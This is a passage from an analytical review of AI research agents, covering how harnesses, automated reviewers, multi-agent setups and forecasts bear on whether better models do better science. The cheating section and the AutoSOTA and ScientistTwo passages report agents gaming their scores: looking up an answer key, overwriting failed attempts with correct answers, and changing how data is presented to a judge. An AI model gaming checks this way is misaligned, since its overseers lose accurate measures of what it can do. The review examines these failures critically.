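| DeepSeek V4 Flash | not tested | 57.1% | 60.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.1% | 58.1% | 56.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.3% | not tested | 56.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 54.4% | not tested |

MiniMax-M2.7 scored about the same in every harness, while Opus 4.7 did best in the minimal one, Mini-SWE-Agent. Opus led MiniMax by 11.5 points there and by 6.1 in Claude Code. Wang and colleagues conclude that a strong model can do better in a simple harness, which leaves it free to work in its own way, than in an elaborate one. This would mean that the effects of model and harness multiply, with the stronger model gaining more from the better harness.

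The evidence for this is weak. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.6 also varied by about 5 points between harnesses, nearly as much as Opus, so MiniMax may just be unusually steady. Opus completed only five more of the 82 tasks in the minimal harness than in Claude Code. At a success rate of about 65%, the standard error of a single score is around 5 points, so a gap of 6 points could easily be chance. Unlike the totals for the other two harnesses, those for Hermes Agent also don't match its scores on the four types of task, which imply 62.2% for Opus instead of 64.6%.

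The best harness overall wasn't the best on every task. Opus scored lowest in Claude Code, but that was the only combination that detected the made-up data. For the models with reported averages, agents took about 9 steps per task in Hermes Agent and about 16 in Mini-SWE-Agent, so comparing harnesses partly means comparing inference-time compute. Almost all the tasks took under ten minutes, and a minimal harness might do worse in a run that lasts for days and needs careful notes.

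The Agentic Scientist ran for much longer, and the choice of harness made little difference to the average paper score. But Lange and colleagues found that the harnesses' ranking changed with the model. OpenCode came last with GPT-5.6 Sol but first with Opus 5 and with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The companies' own harnesses had no consistent advantage. Codex tied with Pi with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Code came between OpenCode and Pi with Opus 5. With five tasks and one run per task, chance could produce these changes in ranking, especially when the differences are small.

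The best harness for today's model may not be the best for the next one, so a team that upgrades its model without testing other harnesses may miss part of the gain. Comparing two models in a single harness can also mislead, because the harness may suit one of them better.

### Spending and the quality of the work

*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) examines whether the leading models are those that used the most compute, as one might expect if extra compute mattered as much as model quality. It uses Scientist World, a collection of 1,000 research problems that AI agents built from published papers. Each problem comes with a reproduced version of the source paper's method, and a new method is scored by how far it improves on that version, with zero meaning no improvement. To limit costs, the comparison covers only ten of the cheaper problems.

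Each model worked in two modes with the same compute budget. In the first, it received the code for the paper's method and tried to improve it. In the second, it received only the problem and had to design a method from scratch. Anthropic's Fable 5 was the best at improving methods. Fable 5.1 was either the best at designing them or second to Fable 5, and the open model GLM 5.2 was third. A model's rank in one mode was only loosely related to its rank in the other. Starting code therefore helps some models more than others, much as a harness does, and a single ranking of models for research would hide this. But with ten problems, part of the mismatch is probably noise.

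Compute hours and the number of turns an agent took each explained 2% or less of the variation in scores. Lu, Konan and Liu conclude that the leading models don't score higher by using more compute or taking more turns.

That is a fair description of these runs, but it doesn't show that extra compute has no effect. The agents chose how much of their budget to use. If strong models finished quickly while weak ones spent hours on bugs, the overall correlation would hide any benefit of working longer. To measure that benefit, the team would have to give the same model different budgets on the same problem. Zheng and colleagues came much closer to this by following each run over time, and they found gains.

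The team's explanation is that better models do better research. A language model rated each attempt on creativity, engineering, rigour, significance and depth without seeing the score, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the models' actual scores. Some of this agreement is built in, because "significance" meant how far the attempt moved the metric. The ratings also can't show that better research caused the higher scores, since a judge may rate work as rigorous or creative partly because the experiment visibly succeeded.

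### When several agents help

A harness can also divide the work among several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* distinguishes between tasks that an agent can answer in one go and tasks in which it must keep acting and reacting. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, results improve steadily as agents are added, reaching 89% with five. On tasks that need sustained interaction, coordination overhead and the spread of errors matter more.

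The paper calls the main drawback of using a group of agents a "coordination tax". A single agent has everything it has done in one history, but a group has to compress what each member knows into messages, which lose detail and take time to read. If every agent sends a 500-token message to all the others in each round, each agent has to read 2,000 tokens per round in a group of five and 63,500 in a group of 128.

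In their mathematics experiment, Lange and colleagues ran The Agentic Scientist with one, two and four workers, all using Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. Two workers matched a single worker's best score in less than half the time, but four did no better than two. They suggest that workers in larger groups tend to pursue similar small improvements. Preventing two workers from sharing what they had learned slowed progress but didn't significantly change the final scores. Sharing made a much larger difference in AIRA2, which used eight workers and longer runs.

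Larger groups of agents can work well if the harness limits how much each agent has to read. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes ScaleMAS, a design in which agents post messages to a shared store and build on what they find there, without being assigned jobs or waiting for one another. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, results kept improving up to 128 agents. Other designs showed diminishing or negative returns, which the paper attributes to the lack of a limit on how much each agent reads.

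The design also tolerates a failing agent. Seven working agents scored 19.4%, and adding an eighth that failed at every step did not change the score. In a workflow that assigns each agent a necessary step, that agent could have ruined the run.

The coordination tax depends partly on the harness, so a limit of two or four workers in one system may not hold in another. It is less clear whether stronger models would gain as much from a large group. A stronger model might make better use of the other agents' messages, or it might find most of the evidence alone and have little need for them.

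## Whether higher scores mean better science

Most of the gains described so far are in scores. The Automated Reviewer grades papers from The AI Scientist, and a leaderboard ranks competition solutions. If stronger models raise these scores without doing better research, the upward trends could continue while the science stays much the same.

### What an acceptance from the Automated Reviewer is worth

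Yamada and colleagues tested the Automated Reviewer on submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its decisions. They used papers from 2017 to 2024, whose decisions the underlying model might have seen in training, and papers from 2025, after the model's training data ended. For comparison, they used an experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference, that measured how well human reviewers agree.

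| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Accepts, of papers that humans rejected | Rejects, of papers that humans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 66% | 52% | 17% |
| Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Flipping a coin gives 50%. The drop from 69% to 66% is within the margin of error, so remembered decisions probably helped the Automated Reviewer very little.

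Humans and the Automated Reviewer both reach 66%, but they make opposite mistakes. Human reviewers reject about half of the papers that other humans accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the papers that humans rejected. The second mistake is worse for judging automated research because it lets weak papers pass.

How often an acceptance is right also depends on how many of the submitted papers deserve it. If that share is q, the share of the Automated Reviewer's acceptances that are right is

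$$\frac{0.83\,q}{0.83\,q+0.52\,(1-q)}$$

| Papers that deserve acceptance | Automated Reviewer's acceptances that are right | Human reviewers' acceptances that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (the 2025 test set) | 56% | 69% |
| 32% (the acceptance rate at ICLR 2025) | 43% | 57% |
| 5% | 8% | 13% |

If 320 of 1,000 papers deserve acceptance, the Automated Reviewer accepts about 266 of them and 354 of the others. If only 50 deserve it, the reviewer accepts about 42 of them and 494 of the others. A system that rarely writes a good paper would therefore still get more than half of its papers accepted. The reviewer's 52% rate of accepting undeserving papers is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the 43% in the table could be anywhere from 39% to 48%.

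Rejections are better evidence. When 32% of papers deserve acceptance, only 14% of those that the Automated Reviewer rejects do.

Yamada and colleagues also report that the Automated Reviewer beats humans on F1, scoring 0.67 on the 2025 papers against 0.49 for humans. F1 combines the share of acceptances that are right with the share of good papers accepted, and lenient reviewers tend to score higher on it. A reviewer that accepted every paper in the 2025 set would score 0.61. The human score also comes from a set with a smaller share of accepted papers, about 29% judging by the published error rates. With that share, the Automated Reviewer would score about 0.53, so most of its lead would disappear.

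All of these figures treat the conference's decision as correct, but conference decisions are inconsistent. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Some of the Automated Reviewer's apparent mistakes may therefore be good papers that human reviewers rejected by chance. An accuracy of 66% is respectable for a target this noisy, but it doesn't make a single acceptance much more informative.

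Random scoring mistakes matter less in the trend of paper scores against release date, because the trend uses average scores and the mistakes cancel out over enough papers. But if the scoring favors something that newer models do more of, such as writing fluently, averaging more papers would not remove that bias.

### Better research or better writing

The Automated Reviewer reads the text of a paper but doesn't run the code behind it. Yamada and colleagues validated it on papers by humans, for whom clear writing and careful research often go together because both take skill and time. A language model can improve a paper's prose, structure and references without running another experiment. If a reviewer's score depended equally on writing and research, papers from a new model that writes 2 points better but does the same research would score 1 point higher.

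Google's ScientistTwo, a system that tries to improve on published machine-learning methods, shows how far a review score can move by itself. It revises each paper in response to an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, also had the papers scored by the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which played no part in the revisions. These are the results for 49 papers:

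| Rounds of revision | ScholarPeer: average score | ScholarPeer: accepted | Stanford reviewer: average score | Stanford reviewer: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 23 | 5.6 | 24 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 39 | 5.8 | 36 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 46 | 5.7 | 34 |

ScholarPeer's average score rose by 2.4 points, while the average from the outside Stanford reviewer rose by 0.1. Both reviewers' results showed some improvement after the first round, when the Stanford reviewer accepted 12 more papers, presumably ones that had been just below its threshold. In the second round, ScholarPeer accepted seven more papers and the Stanford reviewer accepted two fewer. The revisions included new experiments as well as rewriting, so even extra research hardly changed the Stanford reviewer's average.

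The AI Scientist runs its Automated Reviewer after the paper is finished, so the trend in the *Nature* article isn't subject to this direct form of the problem. Newer models could still write in a style that happens to get higher scores from a language-model reviewer.

Lange and colleagues ranked the 70 campaigns of The Agentic Scientist within each task, once by the paper's review score and once by the performance of the program it described. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.44, which suggests that reviews depend at least partly on how well the program performs and not only on the prose.

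The correlation of 0.44 between program performance and review rank means that performance accounts for only about 19% of the variation in ranks. The association was strongest for hyperparameter optimisation and close to zero for learned optimisation. It could also arise without the reviewer responding to the results. If stronger models both write and program better, and model strength has a correlation of 0.66 with both review rank and program performance, then rank and performance will have a correlation of about 0.44 (0.66 × 0.66) even if nothing else links them. Several campaigns by the same model on the same task would show whether its better programs also get better reviews, but Lange and colleagues ran only one for each combination of model and task. They describe the score as a proxy for how a reviewer perceives a paper, not as evidence that the science is correct.

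In a small comparison in the ScientistTwo study, both AI reviewers preferred papers from the version of the system with the smaller average gain. Nam and colleagues ran the system on five problems with two coding agents. With Claude Opus 4.8, the version the reviewers preferred, it succeeded on four problems, with an average gain of 3.8% over the published methods. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it succeeded on three, with an average gain of 16.7%. With so few papers, one large gain could explain the difference in average gain, but the comparison shows that higher review scores don't always accompany larger measured gains.

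### Papers in front of human reviewers

Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers from the template-free version of The AI Scientist to an ICLR 2025 workshop on deep learning ideas that hadn't worked as hoped. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. Only one of the three papers, which reported a negative result, scored above the average acceptance threshold. Its scores of 6, 7 and 6 put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned from the start.

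This workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At that rate, three typical submissions would produce at least one acceptance 97% of the time, so a single acceptance is weak evidence of quality. They would also produce no more than one acceptance about 22% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the papers were below the workshop's usual standard either. One success in three attempts is consistent with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The team's own researchers judged that one paper was good enough for the workshop and none for the main conference.

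People also selected the three papers, picking the most promising outputs at each stage and checking that the idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and correctly carried out the idea, and that the formatting was right. Yamada and colleagues point out that without this filtering, the system would have produced the same three papers along with others, at a higher total cost. But someone would still have had to find those three among the rest, and a reviewer who reads only the text can't check whether the code does what the paper claims.

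People helped more with a later successful paper. Lange and colleagues used a development version of The Agentic Scientist for the paper, which ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted as a talk. People chose the direction and the benchmarks. Before submission, they added text equal to 17.5% of the manuscript's length and deleted 10.7%. They removed citations that didn't support the claims attached to them, and changed a claim that the new method significantly exceeded a standard one to say that the two were on par. The team therefore presents the paper as the work of researchers using a tool.

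*Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* describes four research projects attempted by six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that requires an AI to be the primary author. Nam and colleagues gave four papers accepted there to their two AI reviewers, and neither reviewer would have accepted any of them for a leading conference. An acceptance therefore means little unless we know the venue’s standard and how many attempts failed.

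### Open questions graded by the people who asked them

Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who would know a research question better than an ordinary reviewer does. In their "shadow evaluation", they give an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper and have the paper's authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The answer isn't online yet, so the agent can't look it up.

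They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the structure of the personas that a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect shifts in the data going into a model for tables. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model calls plus credit for graphics processors. The authors scored its papers on a scale from 1 to 6, giving the one on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1, both clear rejections.

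The agents handled the engineering better than expected. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and compiled complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question on this had expected an endless loop of errors. The agents' early hypotheses also resembled the authors' own.

The agents then showed poor judgement by testing promising ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropping them when the results were weak. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The agent in the other run gave up on building a detector and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. One of the human authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

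A reviewer built into the harness never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they left more than half of their budget for model calls unused. In terms of the repair formula for multi-step runs, they detected the failure but had little chance of fixing it.

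Earlier trial runs with the model's reasoning turned off had the same research failures, but also much worse writing and a poorer literature review. More reasoning therefore improved the most visible parts of a paper but did not change the decisions that led to its rejection. The team didn't put the trial papers through expert review, so we don't know how much their scores would have differed.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose as a possible bias that some members of the core team have publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is near. A bug in the harness reset the agent 14 times in one run and five times in the other. But when the team repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, they saw nearly all the same problems, though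 this agent found a dataset with a real shift.

The experiment measures how well one generation of models performs, so it can't show a trend. It didn't include Anthropic's newer Opus 5, and the team couldn't use Fable 5 because Anthropic limits its abilities in frontier AI research. Repeating the evaluation with successive models on new unpublished questions would be an unusually direct test of whether better models do better research, because fluent writing is less likely to impress graders who have spent months on the same problem.

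### Rigour and novelty among 936 agents

A much larger study, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the preprint platform alphaXiv, appeared in November 2026. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small open language models. People chose broad themes and supplied computers, while agents chose the hypotheses and designs. According to *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

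The researchers compared 202 of the agents' studies with 202 human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the full texts with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher on experimental rigour and 2.08 higher on how well claims matched the evidence. The human papers scored 0.39 higher on novelty and 0.30 higher on significance. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories didn't differ significantly from the human ones. This suggests that the extra rigour came more from the harness than from the models.

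A closer comparison covered continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones:

| Share of papers that | 125 agent studies | 166 human papers |
|---|---|---|
| introduce a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 89% |
| propose a fix that beats the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

Times Higher Education gives the figure as 89%, and Maier gives it as 90%. In most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and stopped there.

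This comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because, unlike their studies, the human papers had all been selected by major conferences, which tend to reject papers without a new idea. The preprints are a fairer comparison group. The novelty gap there was only 0.39 points, although the judges were language models reading text. The true difference between agents and ordinary researchers is probably between these two results.

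Two findings also cast doubt on the agents' high marks for careful claims. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% presented the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect, a basic statistical error that is visible in the text. The journal that the agents ran in the final week flagged exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of submissions.

The journal also tested its referees. Those that read only text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so their objections hardly distinguished the two. Testing criticisms by running code worked better. An editor turned 276 referee criticisms into programs and ran them on the submitted data, and 77 of the 156 major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion. In another case, an agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had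 leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer significant.

Checking code also has limits, because the number of errors an audit reports depends partly on its setup. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested AI audits of programs for scientific problems and found that the wording of the task substantially changed how often the auditor flagged a program. Some flags on supposedly correct programs pointed to real mismatches between the code and its specification, while others came from contradictions in the benchmark's instructions.

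Ahmad and colleagues expect stronger models to remove many of the coding errors, but they write that original questions and lasting conclusions still depend on humans. Their expectation about coding errors fits the results of Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents had little trouble with code. The claim about humans describes the models of 2026, and a study of one twelve-week period can't show how quickly that might change.

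### ScientistTwo and who checked it

Nam and colleagues report far more success. They gave ScientistTwo 107 problems from papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, and it beat the published method on 86. The average gain was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains account for much of the average. On the 33 successful problems from NeurIPS 2025, a run took two to three days and cost about $3,765.

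The system lists the weaknesses of the published method, proposes ideas to fix them, and tests each idea on part of the benchmark before testing it on all of it. As a safeguard, it then runs ablations to find out what produced the gain. On one problem, a new method beat the original on five of six measures, but the system rejected it because the gain came from general training tricks rather than the new idea.

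The rival system AutoSOTA shows that a search optimizing a single score can leave the method unchanged. In one case, it changed only how the data was presented to a language-model judge. When AutoSOTA re-evaluated the result, the score was 0.7557, slightly below the starting score of 0.7586.

Four sets of checks support the results of ScientistTwo:

| Check | Who did it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the scores, references and descriptions hold up? | the developers | all 49 audited papers passed after repairs |
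| Review by ScholarPeer | the AI reviewer used inside the system | accepted 92% of 86 papers |
| Review by the Stanford Agentic Reviewer | an AI reviewer outside the system | accepted 72% of 86 papers |
| Comparison with accepted human papers | nine human reviewers, in a study by the developers | equal overall, on 33 papers |

The audit method comes from *ScientistOne*, an earlier project by Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues at the same Google group. The audit reruns the code, looks for broken rules and invented references, and checks whether the paper matches the code. Before the system corrected its drafts, only 38 of the 49 papers described their code accurately. The team removed a fiftieth paper because it had gained its result by exploiting the scoring. The corrections made the final papers more accurate, but the system repairs the same kinds of error that the audit looks for, so a perfect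 result is little evidence that the papers are free of other kinds. The reported audit also leaves out 37 of the 86 papers.

Rerunning a program can confirm its score, but not that the improvement would appear on new data. ScientistTwo can try up to eight ideas on a problem, and it uses the full benchmark both to pick the best one and to report the gain. Even if none of eight ideas improved on the original, the highest-scoring one would on average appear better by 1.4 times the standard deviation of the noise. AIRA2's hidden evaluation guards against this by reserving some data for the final choice. ScientistTwo's typical gain of 7.7% is probably too large to be luck on a stable benchmark, but its median gain on the four successful ICLR problems was only 2.2%.

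A claim to have beaten the best result also depends on knowing what that result is. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a mathematical search in which an agent took 215 as the record for the size of a certain kind of code. An audit found that the record was 223, which the search never beat. Without the audit, the agent would have rediscovered a publicly available code and reported it as a new record.

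The outside reviewer's 72% also deserves some caution, because this is the same Stanford reviewer that Kirgis and colleagues found to be the most lenient of their tools. It recommended accepting early drafts of papers whose final versions the experts rejected. The nine human reviewers are better evidence. They rated ScientistTwo's papers slightly below the human ones on method (2.9, where 3 means equal) and above them on the choice of baselines and benchmarks (3.5). But the developers ran that study, and the reviewers saw only papers from problems on which the system had succeeded. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most of the evidence comes from the developers and reports finding no public release of the system. An independent group with the code and the 107 problems could settle much of this uncertainty.

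The contrast with Kirgis and colleagues is still informative, because both projects used Opus 4.8 for the experiments and had budgets of a few thousand dollars. Besides the harnesses and graders, the problems differed. ScientistTwo started from a published method with datasets and a measure of success, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. If this difference in problems explains most of the difference in results, a better backbone model should improve research soonest where someone has already defined how to measure success.

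### Cheating and measured time horizons

A model can also cheat when a problem has a defined score. In the 936-agent study, one of the agents' programs looked up the answer key, and another overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their open-ended runs.

Cheating can greatly change a headline measurement. When METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. The time horizon is longer if those runs count as successes than if they count as failures.

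The two ends of that range differ by a factor of about 25, or 4.6 doublings. Yamada and colleagues cite a doubling time of seven months for time horizons, and Redwood Research found one of about three months in later data. At those rates, the choice of counting rule makes a difference equal to between 14 and 32 months of progress.

It isn't clear whether a run in which the model finds the answer key should count as a success or a failure, because the run doesn't show whether the model could have done the task itself. Counting every such run as a failure may therefore underestimate the model. The larger problem for a trend is that the rate of cheating may change from one model to the next. If newer models cheat more often, counting cheating as success makes progress look too fast, while counting it as failure could hide real improvement. Rerunning the affected tasks with the loophole closed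 would give a better estimate than either rule.

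## From pipeline trends to forecasts of automated science

Yamada and colleagues report a trend and also make a forecast. In machine learning, they write, a technique that begins to work despite clear flaws can exceed human performance within a few years as compute, models and methods improve. Because AI can complete ever longer tasks, they think many of their system's coding and debugging problems may soon disappear. They are less sure about other weaknesses, such as models still being easy to fool and often confidently wrong, and they say it isn't clear that models can make great conceptual leaps.

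This forecast goes well beyond the trend in paper scores. For it to be right, the trend would have to continue and to hold in sciences where an experiment takes weeks instead of hours. Better performance on individual tasks would also have to speed up research as a whole.

### Extending the line to late 2026

The Vector Institute, a Toronto research centre where three of the team work, calls the result "a scaling law for scientific quality" in an article titled *The AI Scientist*. It also calls release date a good proxy for a model's capability. Even if the proxy works for past models, a forecast based on release dates assumes that developers will keep improving their models at the same pace.

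A rough check is possible because AI systems have since written papers with models released in 2026. The *Nature* article gives no slope, so the check needs invented values. Suppose that the fitted score was 2 in July 2023 and 4 in July 2025. The second value is plausible, since papers in the team's search-budget experiment scored between 3.2 and 4.0, but the first is a guess. With t in years since July 2023, the straight line through these points is 2 + t. A levelling curve through the same points, on which the gap to a ceiling halves every year, is

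$$s(t) = 4.67 - 2.67\times 2^{-t}$$

| Date | Straight line | Levelling curve |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| July 2024 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| July 2025 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| September 2026 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| July 2028 | 7.0 | 4.6 |

The line and the curve are never more than 0.34 points apart during the two years of the original plot. If the R² of 0.517 comes from 13 evenly spaced averages, a typical model's average lies about 0.65 points from the line, so the plot can't show which shape is right. The two forecasts differ by 0.8 points by September 2026 and by 2.4 points by July 2028.

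The straight-line forecast is also very uncertain. Under the same assumptions, its 95% interval for September 2026 runs from about 3.7 to 6.6, which includes the levelling curve's 4.4. The margin of error is about a quarter larger than the improvement the line predicts for those 14 months, and that ratio doesn't depend on the slope or the invented scores of 2 and 4.

In their October 2026 follow-up, Lange and colleagues tested models released between February and September 2026, from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Newer models still tended to score higher. This is some evidence against a complete plateau, and it doesn't require putting the two studies on one scale. But the levelling curve also rises over those seven months, by 0.15 points, compared with 0.58 for the line. Each average in the follow-up covers five papers. If scores vary by about a point from paper to paper,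 each average has a standard error of 0.45, which makes the two slopes hard to tell apart.

The level of the follow-up's scores is a weaker test of the two forecasts than the direction of those scores, because the workflow, the tasks and the reviewer's instructions changed along with the models. Any of these changes could move a score by 0.8 points, the gap between the forecasts. Lange and colleagues plot the average scores without giving exact values, but even exact values wouldn't show which forecast was more accurate.

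A different reviewer could certainly do so. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two language models each reviewed the same five papers by another autonomous research system twice. Gemini 4 Argon gave an average score of 5.4 and Muse Wonder gave 4.1. On the invented curves, 5.4 would seem to confirm the straight line and 4.1 the levelling curve, although both scores are for the same papers. When the same model reviewed a paper twice, its scores differed by only 0.4 to 0.6 points on average, so most of the 1.3-point gap comes from the reviewers' different standards. Both models gave high marks for correctness and lower ones for novelty, generality and clarity.

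A cleaner test would run the 2026 models in the original system with the original reviewer. Sakana AI has published the code for both versions, so an outside group could do this. The group would also need to rerun the older models on more research ideas, because each original data point is based on only a few papers, which accounts for much of the uncertainty in the forecast.

### Tasks with quick scores

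Nearly all the evidence on research pipelines comes from machine learning, mostly from tasks that a program can score within hours. Fast scoring lets a system try many variants, but the score can improve more than the science does.

In one of the follow-up's highlighted papers, on a tabular-data task, the new method raised balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, from 60.6% to 77.8%, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.1% to 76.6%. In another, on a sparse-autoencoder task, the new method cut reconstruction error by 29% to 54% but took about 40 times as long to fit. It also did worse on one test of its features, so Lange and colleagues don't claim that it makes a language model easier to interpret.

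Another of their experiments shows how well a gain on one task transfers to others. Four combinations of model and harness tried to design an evolution strategy, a method that improves a solution by generating random variations and keeping what works. During the search, the harness scored each design on a simulated robot called Ant. All four combinations beat CMA-ES, a standard evolution strategy, on that measure. The team then tested three of the designs on seven simulated tasks that the search hadn't used:

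| Design by | Unseen tasks with a higher average return than CMA-ES |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 4 of 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3 of 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in Pi | 2 of 7 |

Lange and colleagues credit the first design with matching or beating CMA-ES on five of the seven tasks, counting a near tie as a match. But on Hopper, a one-legged robot, it scored 861 against 1,464 for CMA-ES. All these tasks ran in the same kind of simulator, so moving to a real robot would be a much bigger change than moving from Ant to Hopper.

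But in a fourth experiment, the system found the cause of a problem as well as raising the score. It was working on a method that stores a document in a small add-on to a language model, so that the model can answer questions without rereading the document. The method confused facts when a document contained several. Redesigning the network and adding training objectives helped little, and the best version without access to the question got 51.7% of answers right. The system then tried selecting the relevant part of the stored document after seeing the question, which raised accuracy to 90.8%, and two smaller changes raised it to 98.0%. The test used artificial documents, though, and Lange and colleagues leave to future work whether the idea helps elsewhere.

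People also did much of the work of turning research questions into tasks a program can score. They prepared all five tasks in the model comparison by hand. The system has an agent that drafts tasks from a written brief. It can draft a simple task such as packing circles, but for larger ones, such as predicting video-game frames, it may fail to write a starting program and tests that fit together.

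Small omissions at this stage can change what the system studies. In one experiment, the system was supposed to develop an unusual method of training neural networks. When the rules didn't explicitly forbid backpropagation, the standard method, it reached 96.9% accuracy on handwritten digits without implementing the unusual one. With the ban, it implemented the unusual method correctly and reached 97.6%. A stronger model might understand such an instruction without the ban, but someone still has to decide what the experiment should study.

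Lange and colleagues accept that their results don't establish whether the workflow would transfer to sciences that need physical experiments or human subjects.

### When a laboratory has to run the experiment

Twenty search cycles of three hours each take two and a half days. If each cycle needed a six-week experiment on living cells, the same search would take more than two years. Running the experiments in parallel would shorten the search, but every extra experiment needs materials, equipment and usually staff.

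Co-Scientist, from Google, and Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, work in this slower setting. Both appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Juraj Gottweis and colleagues at Google describe their system as a "structured scientific thinking engine" that collaborates with scientists. Its agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in pairs. In one project, it suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Experts chose from these suggestions, and some of the chosen drugs slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in laboratory tests.

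Robin takes part in more of the research cycle. Its agents read the literature on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed treating it by helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. Researchers tested the drugs it suggested and gave it the data. Robin analysed the results, proposed a follow-up experiment and suggested more drugs, including ripasudil, which doctors already use to treat glaucoma. People still carried out the laboratory work, and a result in cells doesn't show that a drug will help patients.

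Co-Scientist does have a curve of quality against compute, but the system supplies the ratings itself. It gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, as in chess, and the winner of a comparison takes points from the loser. If one hypothesis leads another by Δ points, its expected chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A hypothesis rated 200 points above another has a 76% chance of beating it in a comparison. The ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system used more compute on a research goal. The Google team also checked the ratings on science exam questions with known answers, and higher-rated answers were more often right.

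This supports using the ratings to choose among ideas, but it doesn't measure how many more ideas would succeed in a laboratory. An Elo rating is relative, so a rise means later hypotheses beat earlier ones in the system's own comparisons. If the system's judge tends to pick more detailed proposals, the ratings will rise as proposals become more detailed, even if they are no more likely to be true. The Automated Reviewer has a similar weakness, but researchers at least compared its decisions with human reviewers' decisions.

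Slow experiments don't necessarily make a better model less valuable. Suppose that 5% of one model's ideas would work in the laboratory and 10% of a better model's would, and that ideas succeed independently:

| Ideas the laboratory can test | At least one success, 5% model | At least one success, 10% model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 100 | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

The better model doubles the chance of success with one test, but its advantage almost disappears with a hundred. A laboratory that can run only a few experiments could therefore gain more from a better model than a machine-learning team that can run hundreds, provided that the model is better at choosing ideas in the laboratory's field.

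The gain in speed would be smaller. If a project spends two weeks on reading, planning and analysis for every eight weeks in the laboratory, an AI system that did the first part instantly would shorten each cycle from ten weeks to eight, so the laboratory would complete 25% more cycles a year. Measuring how improvements in models carry over to this kind of science would require several generations of models, each choosing experiments for the same laboratory. Neither Co-Scientist nor Robin provides such a series.

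### Research inside the AI companies

AI companies should be among the first to benefit, because their research runs mostly on computers and they have early access to the best models. Anthropic has reported several measures of its own research in 2026. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) discussed a further one, from OpenAI, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* They give very different impressions:

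| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Work led by Claude | share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads under human supervision | under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Training-code speed-up | how many times faster training code runs after a Claude model has improved it | from 3 times to 52 times |
| Overall pace | how fast Anthropic's research progresses as a whole | no sustained doubling |
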